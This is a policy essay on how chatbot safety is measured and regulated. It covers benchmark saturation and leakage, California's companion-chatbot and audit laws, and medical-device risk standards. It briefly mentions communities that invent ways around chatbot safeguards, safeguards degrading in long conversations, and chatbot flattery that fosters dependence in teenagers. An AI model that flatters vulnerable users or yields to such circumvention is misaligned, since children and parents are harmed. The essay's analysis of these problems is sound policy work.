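A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. HELM Safety has four datasets that plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests, and Stewart and colleagues found three of them saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Models may really have learned to refuse such requests, which would be good news. A saturated test is useless for ranking the leading models, but it could still serve as a minimum standard, like a routine brake test that almost every car passes. The remaining failures may still be unacceptable, since an average failure rate of 6% to 8% would be alarming if the prompts came from suicidal teenagers.

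Leakage occurs when test items get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documented it in tests of ability. After answering one test question, some models went on to write out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Without credit for leaked items, its average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. Two of the others lost only about 1.5 points, so leakage on that scale is avoidable.

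Safety tests can also leak into training data, sometimes openly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a method for stopping models from refusing harmless requests. Its training data include 250 prompts from XSTest, a published benchmark for this problem, and its evaluation also uses the benchmark's 250 harmless prompts. Training on these examples may well improve the model, but a high score on the same prompts is weak evidence of how it will treat a question it has never seen.

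Leakage and saturation make each other worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to leak, so most of the remaining information comes from a few hard items that have not leaked. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed considers a prompt valid only until its author shares it and estimates an expiry date for each dataset.

The meaning of "safe" also changes. The same developer had seen a wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of health misinformation would not include. Another developer described online communities that keep inventing ways around safeguards. People's expectations of a chatbot may also change as they use it more.

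Even so, only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. The other four had made no updates and planned none, mainly because updating takes a lot of resources and brings little reward. One had meant to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after getting no feedback on whether anyone used it.

### What companies use instead

The interviewees who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their safety evaluations. They relied on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of real use and user feedback, and they kept adapting these methods. One suspected that companies develop and publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

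Five interviews cannot establish what a whole industry does. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media, and the participants may have wanted to appear competent. Companies' own publications are another reason for caution. Desai and colleagues list the benchmarks that companies reported in recent model releases, including BBQ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

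The two findings are compatible if companies publish benchmark scores for outsiders but use internal evidence to decide whether to release a model. The internal evidence is probably better because it comes from real conversations and covers new problems sooner. But parents see only the published score and cannot find out whether the company's engineers take it seriously.

### Why public tests are still worth having

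Outsiders can check a public benchmark. Yu and colleagues published their inputs, so any reader can find the two wrong rows and correct them from the appendix. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its reported 39% improvement in suicide and self-harm tests in this way.

Checking can also take little work when earlier results are public. Stewart and colleagues did not have to test any models, because HELM Safety publishes the result for every prompt. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip to collect their results, but they have released the data, so a researcher can compare a new benchmark with dozens of others without collecting those results again.

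Academics can also compare products without the developers' approval, whereas companies have managed to keep systems out of AILuminate's results. One of Li's interviewees thought safety benchmarks could hold developers accountable without being influenced by the developers' own interests. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others in the field, argues that safety is a good subject for publicly funded research because companies give it less priority, as it is hard to make money from. The argument is plausible, even though the researchers making it would benefit from such funding.

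Academic independence has limits, though. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and that both kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Google supported the HarmBench audit and employs three of its authors, as the paper discloses. Companies can also influence a benchmark without paying for it. All five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared took their harms from companies' usage policies, so they may not test for harms that the companies leave out.

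### Who chose the threshold?

Benchmark authors typically rank models and leave readers to judge which scores are good enough. Nobody gave them the authority to decide how much harm the public should accept, and most do not claim it. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method supports its conclusion, but they have no special authority to decide whether one unsafe reply in a hundred is tolerable.

Authors still set a threshold whenever they define an unsafe answer, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a law allowed no more than 20% of answers to be unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer rated 12% of the answers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts as unsafe, so they would pass with that scorer, but they would fail with the other four. If the law did not name a scorer, a company could pick the one that suited it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell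 warn that rules have this problem when they require developers to test their models but do not specify what counts as valid evidence.

Yu and colleagues found that 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards, as *AIR-Bench 2024* does. A list of harms drawn from these sources has a better claim to public support than one based on the benchmark designers' own preferences. But regulations that name a harm seldom set an acceptable failure rate, so the designers still have to choose one or avoid the question.

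Agreement among experts would not be enough either. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop concluded that safety has no single concise definition and depends on context, such as who is using the system and how widely it is used. They also wanted shared benchmarks covering a variety of safety problems. They are well qualified to build these, but almost all of them came from American universities, and parents of teenage users had no part in the discussion.

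Benchmark authors can make the choice easier for those who do have a public mandate. They could report results under several scoring rules and limits, with the uncertainty in each, and show which products would fail in each case. Legislators who wanted a 1% limit would then know whether it would remove one chatbot from the market or all of them.

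## What happens when legislators and regulators write the definition?

California's legislators have the public mandate that benchmark authors lack, and they have used it to pass two laws on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and its successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The final Senate vote was 39 to 0, and most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess the risks to children and to submit to independent audits.

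### Which chatbots count as companions

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (GovBuddy, *SB 243*, 2025). Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a company can't avoid it by marketing its product as a homework helper. SB 1119 keeps this definition.

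In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), names ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots. California therefore covers products that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules mostly miss.

The definition leaves out bots used only for work such as customer service, and video game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything else outside the game. It also leaves out voice assistants on stand-alone devices, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A talking toy that acts as a child's friend would probably be covered.

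SB 243 gave minors extra protection only when the operator knew they were minors, so a company had a reason not to find out. Under SB 1119, operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will largely determine age by receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system. Website operators must meet the standard in a 2024 social media law, whose draft regulations do not accept a user's own statement of age.

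A company may also ban children. It then has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids most of the other new duties. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had already announced a ban on under-18s after several lawsuits. SB 1119 could lead other companies to do the same instead of making their chatbots safer, which would leave teenagers with fewer chatbots to use.

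### Which harms a company must assess

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists four "covered harms":

- physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable;
- psychological or emotional harm that is severe, reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child";
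- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The second harm caused the most argument. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the wording was nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience. The wording also creates a problem for vulnerable children, because a "reasonable child" may not have obsessive-compulsive disorder or feel worthless every night, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the same reply can help one person and harm another. Suicide is physical harm, however, so the company would have to consider that danger regardless of how a typical child would react.

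The assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm, and cite the public benchmarks and research that the company consulted. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing no other tests. This rule is sensible because most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed test only single exchanges.

Still, the operator chooses the tests. The July draft would have required it to assess the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use. The final law dropped these requirements and the annual schedule, which the business coalition had called overly prescriptive. The law requires an operator to publish a child safety policy but not its test results.

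### Settings and behaviour fixed in the statute

Legislators left less to the company's judgement when they turned to product design. Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion chatbot must do the following for a child:

- keep no memory of earlier conversations for use in later ones;
- send no push notifications;
- end any continuous session after one hour;
- stop after two hours a day in total, counting all the operator's companion chatbots.

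Without a linked parent account, nobody can change these settings.

Under these defaults, the chatbot could not build on the previous night's conversation with the fifteen-year-old in the invented example, and a teenager who sent two messages a minute could send only 120 before the session ended. Users aged 16 or 17 may return to stored conversations. For them, a company may turn memory on by default only if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading, which OpenAI acknowledged can happen in long conversations.

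SB 1119 also avoids one danger in the APA's advice to limit memory, because information needed to keep a child safe does not count as memory under the law. A chatbot could therefore forget what a teenager said about school but keep a note that the teenager mentioned suicide last week.

The law sets exact time limits, but these restrict use rather than harm. The committee's July analysis contains no evidence for choosing one hour and two hours. A teenager who reaches the limit on one company's chatbot can switch to another's, and the law makes no exception for someone who is in distress when the time runs out. TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that fixed limits pre-empt the risk assessment, which is supposed to fit the safeguards to the product. It gave the example of a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

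Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Some would be fairly easy to test for, such as claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest, or telling a child to hide their use from a parent. Others require judgment, such as "excessive praise or flattery" that is out of proportion to the context, or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. One rater could see a warm reply to a teenager who feels worthless as good care, while another could see it as encouraging dependence.

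Both sides influenced this list. The July draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined partly by whether they served to keep users engaged. The business coalition found this too subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The final wording on flattery is simpler but still doesn't specify how much is excessive. A teachers' union and children's advocates wanted a ban on simulated intimacy or friendship. Legislators added romantic interest and claims of a special relationship to the list, but not simulated friendship as such.

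Legislators left a few matters to other authorities. They defined disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards. They also let a chatbot try to diagnose or treat a child only if it is designed to do so and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

The rules for a crisis leave the company more discretion. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may choose the crisis line and not tell the parent at that point. Flagged messages like those in the case Fox News described would not trigger this duty until someone at the company decided that the threat was credible and imminent. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant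 records for at least three years.

### The limit that legislators did not set

California came closest to a limit on harm in bills and drafts that did not become law. AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Read literally, that is close to a limit of zero, because almost any chatbot might encourage self-harm once in a million conversations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of the products.

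Late drafts of SB 1119 took a middle course. Legislative summaries on the news site CalMatters (2026) describe a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor. This duty set no numerical limit either, but it concerned the result, so a company with perfect records could have broken the rule if its chatbot was still too dangerous.

The enacted law has no such duty. It requires measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks identified in the company's own assessment, so a company that does a careless assessment must mitigate fewer risks. A court may eventually have to decide what is reasonable, perhaps by comparing the company's failure rate with its competitors'. Nobody can say in advance whether an unsafe reply in 3% of long test conversations would be lawful.

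The penalties are more precise. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and other protections, but they can't sue under SB 1119 over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit.

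From July 2027, California's SB 243 will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. These counts will be a poor basis for comparing the safety of two chatbots. A high number could mean that many users are in danger or that the operator's crisis detector is too sensitive, and the reports will not count the users the detector missed.

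### Who audits, and against what

SB 1119 has two alternative sections on audits. The second applies if AB 1405, a law on AI auditors that Newsom signed a day earlier, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Most California laws take effect on the first of January after the governor signs them, so the second section will probably apply.

Large operators need a first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Chatbots launched after that date need an audit before release, as does any substantial modification that the operator's assessment shows to be riskier for children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue, probably including those of many specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

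Under the July draft, the state's Attorney General would have written regulations for the audits. The business coalition objected that the legislature should define the role of audits. Legislators removed the Attorney General's task from the final law and listed what an auditor must describe, but did not set criteria for a passing result. The auditor's description must include the company's policies, its measures against each risk, the tests of whether those measures work, and any material departures from the law.

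An auditor can easily check fixed settings, such as whether a session ends after an hour. To check for excessive flattery, an auditor would have to choose a test, a number of conversations and an acceptable failure rate, or else check only that the company has a policy and follows it. SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems", which favours the second, easier option. An audit could then have the same weakness as process standards such as EN 18286.

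AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may conduct AI audits required for compliance with state law. The first child safety audits are due by the same date, so some companies may finish theirs before the register exists.

Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban weakens the rule, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence requirements.

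Parents will learn little from the audits, because operators have to post only a high-level summary on their websites. Operators must also send a somewhat fuller summary to the Attorney General, who may obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Legislators dropped plans for the Attorney General to publish an annual report and for researchers to have access to anonymised audit data.

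### Private verifiers with their own yardsticks

The audits under SB 1119 check whether a company obeys that law. SB 813, signed on the same day as AB 1405, concerns private bodies that assess how risky an AI system is. It calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the enacted text, under which the scheme works as follows:

1. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency publishes application requirements and criteria for becoming an IVO.
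2. An auditor applies and states which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers the applicant's expertise, its independence and how it handles conflicts of interest, and decides whether to designate it.
4. A designated IVO reports on its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature each year.

The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consult consumer groups "as appropriate", but the law does not guarantee them a place in the working groups.

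Because the applicants propose the yardsticks, two IVOs could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot if one used a lenient scorer and the other a strict one. The scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed about the same answers in much the same way. The agency is supposed to align its own criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable, which may narrow the differences, but SB 813 does not require a common scale.

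Companies pay the IVOs that assess them. The payment must be at market rates and cannot depend on the result. But IVOs can still hope for repeat business, and a company that dislikes one IVO's conclusion can hire another next time.

A company can also choose not to hire an IVO. SB 813 does not require verification to sell an AI system in California, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. SB 1119 requires child safety audits for large operators, but the auditor does not have to be an IVO.

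### How the liability shield disappeared

The first draft of SB 813, from March 2025, offered companies much more. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, its certificate would have been a defence in court against anything short of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and told companies that certification could become a strategic asset.

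The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis, applied the idea to companion chatbots. If a certified chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, a bereaved family could not have recovered damages for negligence. The staff argued that a certified company would have little reason to look for new dangers and might prefer not to find any, because knowing about them could make later harm look intentional. They also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

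The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Fathom would have gained customers from a rule that made certificates valuable in court, though that doesn't prove its arguments wrong.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. The group said a company could use compliance with a certifier's good standards as evidence of reasonable care, but injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor.

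The legislature weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats a claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, but evidence can overturn the presumption |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit that followed an identified standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive |

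The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) describes the second stage. By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's main provisions, although a paragraph on court costs still mentioned it.

The final rule leaves room for argument on both sides. Suppose an IVO tested a chatbot in 1,000 long conversations and found few failures. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the company could present the audit as evidence of care. The family could reply that none of the test conversations lasted more than 30 turns, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the audit.

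### A market without a target

SB 813 draws on an idea called regulatory markets. In the full version, a government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to choose and pay one. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve those results. The idea is attractive because legislators, who are slow and often lack technical knowledge, need only choose the results.

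Fathom made this case in January 2026. It said IVOs could adjust as the technology changed, unlike "static regulatory regimes", and compared them to the private board that writes American accounting standards. But public companies have to follow that board's standards, while a chatbot company can ignore every IVO.

The target is also missing. A draft from June 2026 would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the second set was to cover whether a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose and the people it affected. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, said the state would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would verify them.

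The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for health care, transport, education and every other use of AI. The objection is fair for technical methods but less persuasive for acceptable risk, because people don't need to be engineers to decide how many failures parents should have to tolerate. The final law left out the commission, and no other state body took over setting the outcomes. IVOs therefore propose metrics without publicly set outcomes to measure against.

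Removing the shield also removed the main reason for companies to take part. TechNet had complained in January that the framework lacked "clear incentives". Companies may still want an IVO's report to reassure business customers or to use in court, but those that expect a bad result have good reason to stay out. The scheme could then cover mostly the companies that need it least, much as AILuminate's results omit products whose makers refused to take part.

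Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two audit laws as only a first step and predicted in an interview with MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois already requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. A discussion draft of a federal bill would require such companies to hire licensed IVOs to check them twice a year. If a later law required chatbot companies to use IVOs, the criteria that applicants propose by 2028 could become binding without any vote on the risk levels they contain.

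### Leaving the definition to courts

New Jersey's bill A5607 would instead impose strict product liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless but generally has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. The legislature would not have to list harmful replies or choose time limits, but courts would have to decide what makes a chatbot defective.

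American courts often approach that question by asking whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. In the teenager's case, the family might show that the company could have ended the conversation earlier or repeated its safety checks as it got longer. The company might reply that these changes would have made the chatbot worse for millions of other users. A jury would weigh these arguments after hearing the details of one death.

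A lawsuit has advantages over a general test. A court can order the company to hand over internal records, so the jury may see evidence that no benchmark author or parent could obtain. Courts can also deal with new kinds of harm that legislators did not foresee. But they usually act only after someone has been hurt. One verdict may not tell another company what failure rate is acceptable, and two juries could disagree about similar products.

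Many cases never produce a definition of "safe". After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, a lawsuit partly blamed a Character.AI chatbot with which he had formed a romantic relationship. A Florida judge rejected the company's free speech defence and let the case go forward on a product liability theory, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

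Free speech law could also limit the definitions legislators can write. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a vague ban on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff argued that the state may stop an AI system that operates on its own, because no human's speech is at stake, but acknowledged that courts were only beginning to consider the issue. A narrow rule, such as a ban on AI systems claiming to be human, seems easier to defend than one about excessive praise.

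In October 2026, eight states sued over OpenAI's safety claims. Such a case depends less on a general definition of "safe" than on whether the company described its product accurately, and it gives legal force to the definitions companies write for themselves. If a company tells parents that its chatbot steers suicidal teenagers toward help, a court can compare that promise with the records. However, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

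In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and freedom for outsiders to evaluate systems and publish the findings without the company's approval. The last request went further than SB 1119, which does not give outside researchers a right to test anything. The attorneys general wanted "reasonable and appropriate" tests but did not set a passing score, and neither did the laws that followed.

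### Who supported the laws

SB 1119 had support from Common Sense Media, the Los Angeles school district, Mothers Against Media Addiction and several groups that campaign for stricter rules on technology. Some of these supporters wanted a stronger bill. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, mainly because of the cost of audits, vague definitions and the risk of lawsuits. Legislators met several of their requests in the final law. It exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032, requires audits every two years instead of every year, and omits the punitive damages that were in the July draft.

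OpenAI became involved earlier, at the start of 2026, when it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots that would have put their text directly to voters. Child safety and civil society groups attacked the idea of a company writing its own regulations, and one of them, Children Now, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media put it on hold. Legislators then built on its framework, so the regulated company helped set the law's starting point. But the legislators held public hearings, where opponents could ask for changes and see which ones the committee accepted.

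Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405. The company risked little by doing so, since SB 813 does not oblige it to hire anyone and a favourable audit could help it in court. OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on AI models' capabilities. Such rules would suit dangers like cyberattacks, but a model's capabilities are a poor guide to whether a chatbot will make a lonely teenager more dependent on it.

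### One national rule or many state rules

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit laws. It argued that separate rules for California could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, has also argued against a patchwork of state rules. The concern is that a company selling one chatbot across the country would have to satisfy many definitions of "safe", which would cost money and might not make anyone safer. Start-ups would suffer most because they have fewer lawyers to deal with each state's rules.

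TechNet showed how such conflicts arise even within California. SB 243 required a break reminder every three hours for minors, while the draft of SB 1119 had its own rule on periodic notices. Companies could not tell whether obeying one meant obeying the other. Legislators solved this by deleting SB 243's provisions on minors, but they have no power to repeal rules in New York or Colorado.

Companies may be able to use some of the same work to comply with overlapping laws. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods of estimating age to satisfy both California and Colorado law. Under SB 1119, a company can also use a risk assessment or audit done for another law if its scope is similar enough. Different numerical limits would be harder to reconcile. If one state allowed unsafe replies in 1% of test conversations and another in 3%, a company would probably build for the stricter state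 or sell different versions. California's chatbot laws don't create this conflict because they set no failure rate.

Consumer and children's groups start from the harm that occurs while companies wait for a single rule. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity opposed the first draft of SB 813, arguing that AI should be regulated like any other product that can do substantial harm. State officials make a similar case. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed that state's audit law, he said that states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Newsom also called for national regulation when he signed California's laws.

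Both sides say they would accept a good national rule, but they disagree about what should happen until one exists. Another year without state rules would spare companies the cost of complying with laws that Congress may replace. It would also leave those companies to decide what is safe for a fifteen-year-old who already talks to a chatbot every night.

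## What do medical device standards show?

California's SB 1119 lets a chatbot try to diagnose or treat a child only if the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Device regulators have worked for decades on how much risk a product may pose to the people it is meant to help, and chatbots now raise the same question. The regulators share this work with legislators, standards committees and manufacturers.

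### How the American system divides the work

US law requires a reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk to decide how much proof each needs. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from workshops on medical devices and four other fields. It explains that Class III devices such as pacemakers, which could seriously injure a patient if they failed, always need testing, however closely they resemble an older device. Lower-risk devices have quicker routes to market.

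The FDA "recognises" certain technical standards, including ISO 14971 on risk management. According to the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a manufacturer may satisfy part of the review before sale by declaring that its device conforms to a recognised standard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that a declaration is not necessarily enough for approval. Committees write the standards, but a public official can still refuse a device that needs review.

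### ISO 14971 step by step

ISO 14971 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips convened the international working group responsible for the standard. As van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

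1. Set criteria for acceptable risk, based on a policy from top management.
2. Identify hazards, both in the intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the maker did not intend but could readily predict.
3. Estimate the severity and probability of each harm.
4. Compare each risk with the criteria.
5. Control the risks that fail, check that the controls have not created new risks, and estimate again.
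6. Weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits, and tell users about the significant ones.
7. After release, actively collect information about the device and return to the earlier steps if a new hazard appears.

The standard ranks designs that remove the danger as the best control, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings. A chatbot company that followed this order could not start with a disclaimer, but AILuminate's judges look only for a disclaimer in medical, legal and financial advice.

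If a risk is still too high and the maker cannot practicably reduce it, the maker may assess whether the device's benefits outweigh it. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the maker must change the device, restrict its use (for instance by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon the device.

AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of the standard, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria, but its scope clause "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The introduction acknowledges that doctors, governments, patients and the public may each value a risk differently, then leaves the judgement to the manufacturer. The American working group that adopted the text had a co-chair from the FDA, and most of its members came from device makers and consultancies. Its member list includes two universities but no patients'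 organisation.

Manufacturers' own criteria for acceptable risk can differ widely. One example from the Johner Institute is that no device may carry a risk of death, which the institute notes could keep some devices off the market. Another is that risks causing no measurable harm are generally acceptable. That rule would benefit a company whose product makes people lonelier in ways that nobody measures.

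For conventional devices, other documents fill much of the gap. Van Vroonhoven stresses that manufacturers need to combine ISO 14971 with standards for particular devices and dangers, some of which supply technical solutions, and with regulations that may set limits. An engineer worried about electric shock can look up what others have agreed, but a chatbot company has no comparable document on how many suicidal users its chatbot may fail to notice.

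### A risk table for a wellness chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for managing stress, and users hold a million conversations with it each day. ISO 14971 lets the company split the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The safety team might start with a table like this one, whose numbers are all invented.

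| Dangerous situation | Severity | Situations per million conversations (P1) | Chance of harm in each (P2) | Harms per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suicidal user gets no crisis contact | Fatal | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A user with an eating disorder gets dieting tips | Critical | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| An isolated user comes to depend on the chatbot | Major | 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 250 |
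| A user loses sleep by talking late | Minor | 50,000 | 1 in 5 | 10,000 |

If management has decided to accept up to one death per million conversations, the first risk is well within the limit. But 0.1 deaths a day is about 37 a year, so a company with the same chatbot and a limit of one death a year would have to reject the risk. Both criteria are objective, and both companies could follow ISO 14971. Van Vroonhoven notes that makers may count probability per use, per hour, per device or within a population. In this example, the choice of unit affects whether the 37 deaths a year are apparent.

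The stricter company would then turn to risk controls. A detector that caught 90% of the missed crises would cut expected deaths to about four a year, still above the company's limit. The company would also have to count the people who received a crisis message they didn't need, because the standard requires it to assess any new risks a control creates.

P2 is the weakest number in the table. An engineer can measure the current that leaks from a machine, but nobody has shown how chatbots' failures in tests translate into harm to users. If a missed crisis led to death once in 100 times instead of once in 1,000, the estimate would rise from 37 deaths a year to 365. The table could therefore make a guess look like a measurement. It would still be better than a bare score such as "91% compliant", because outsiders who saw the table could challenge each assumption.

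### How intended use keeps general chatbots out

The FDA's device rules apply only to devices, and whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended use. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress excluded software that is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

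The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a revised policy issued in January, allows a company to claim that its product helps users relax, manage stress or improve their self-esteem. The company may also claim that software tracking sleep, work and exercise can, as part of a healthy lifestyle, help people live well with anxiety. A claim to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. Two apps could therefore give the same user the same reply, and the FDA might regulate only the one whose maker claimed it helps treat a disorder.

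The policy also requires a wellness product to be low-risk, but its test for risk focuses on physical dangers. The criteria are whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. The FDA could perhaps apply the last criterion to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Much wellness software would never be tested, though, because the statute itself excludes it. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's note, distinguishes this software from other wellness products, which the FDA chooses not to pursue. The FDA can change that enforcement policy itself, but it would need Congress to change the statute.

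The policy warns that a product's inclusion does not establish that it is safe or effective. A buyer could easily assume the opposite.

A general chatbot is even less likely to fall under the device rules, because its maker can present it as a tool for homework, recipes and computer code. California's companion chatbot laws avoid this problem because they apply based on what a system can do.

### What the FDA's advisers said about AI therapists

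On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

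The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot to treat major depression in adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Members saw benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. They wanted a doctor to evaluate each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also asked for clinical trials with a stronger comparison than patients on a waiting list, and for statistics on the warning signs the chatbot missed.

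The FDA then asked about versions that patients with a diagnosis could buy without a prescription, that would diagnose depression by themselves, or that would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered all of these significantly riskier than the prescription version, and thought the one covering several conditions was the riskiest. For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted large trials involving child specialists, strict limits on use and continuous oversight by clinicians. Members expressed "strong discomfort" with any use by this age group without a prescription.

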